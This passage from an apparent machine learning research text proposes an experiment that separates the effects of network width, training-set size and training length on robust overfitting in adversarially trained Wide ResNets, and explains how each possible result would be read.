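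No study has varied network size, amount of data and training length independently. Rice's team varied only width. Wang and Pang's team varied the amount of data and the training length for one network. Bartoldson's team showed each image once, so the training length depended on the amount of data. To separate the three effects, a study could train Wide ResNets with width factors of 4, 10 and 20 on 50,000, 200,000 and a million images, for several training lengths. It would retune the smoothing penalty for each width and run AutoAttack on the test set and on a fixed sample of the original training images.

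Some runs would have to last longer in proportion to the data, so that the network sees each image the same number of times whatever the size of the dataset. If the late decline in robust test accuracy returned in these runs at every width, repeated exposure would be the cause, and the generated images would have helped mainly by reducing it. If the decline did not return, the variety of the images would matter in its own right. If the network had too few parameters, robust training error would stay high however long the run lasted and would fall only when the network grew.
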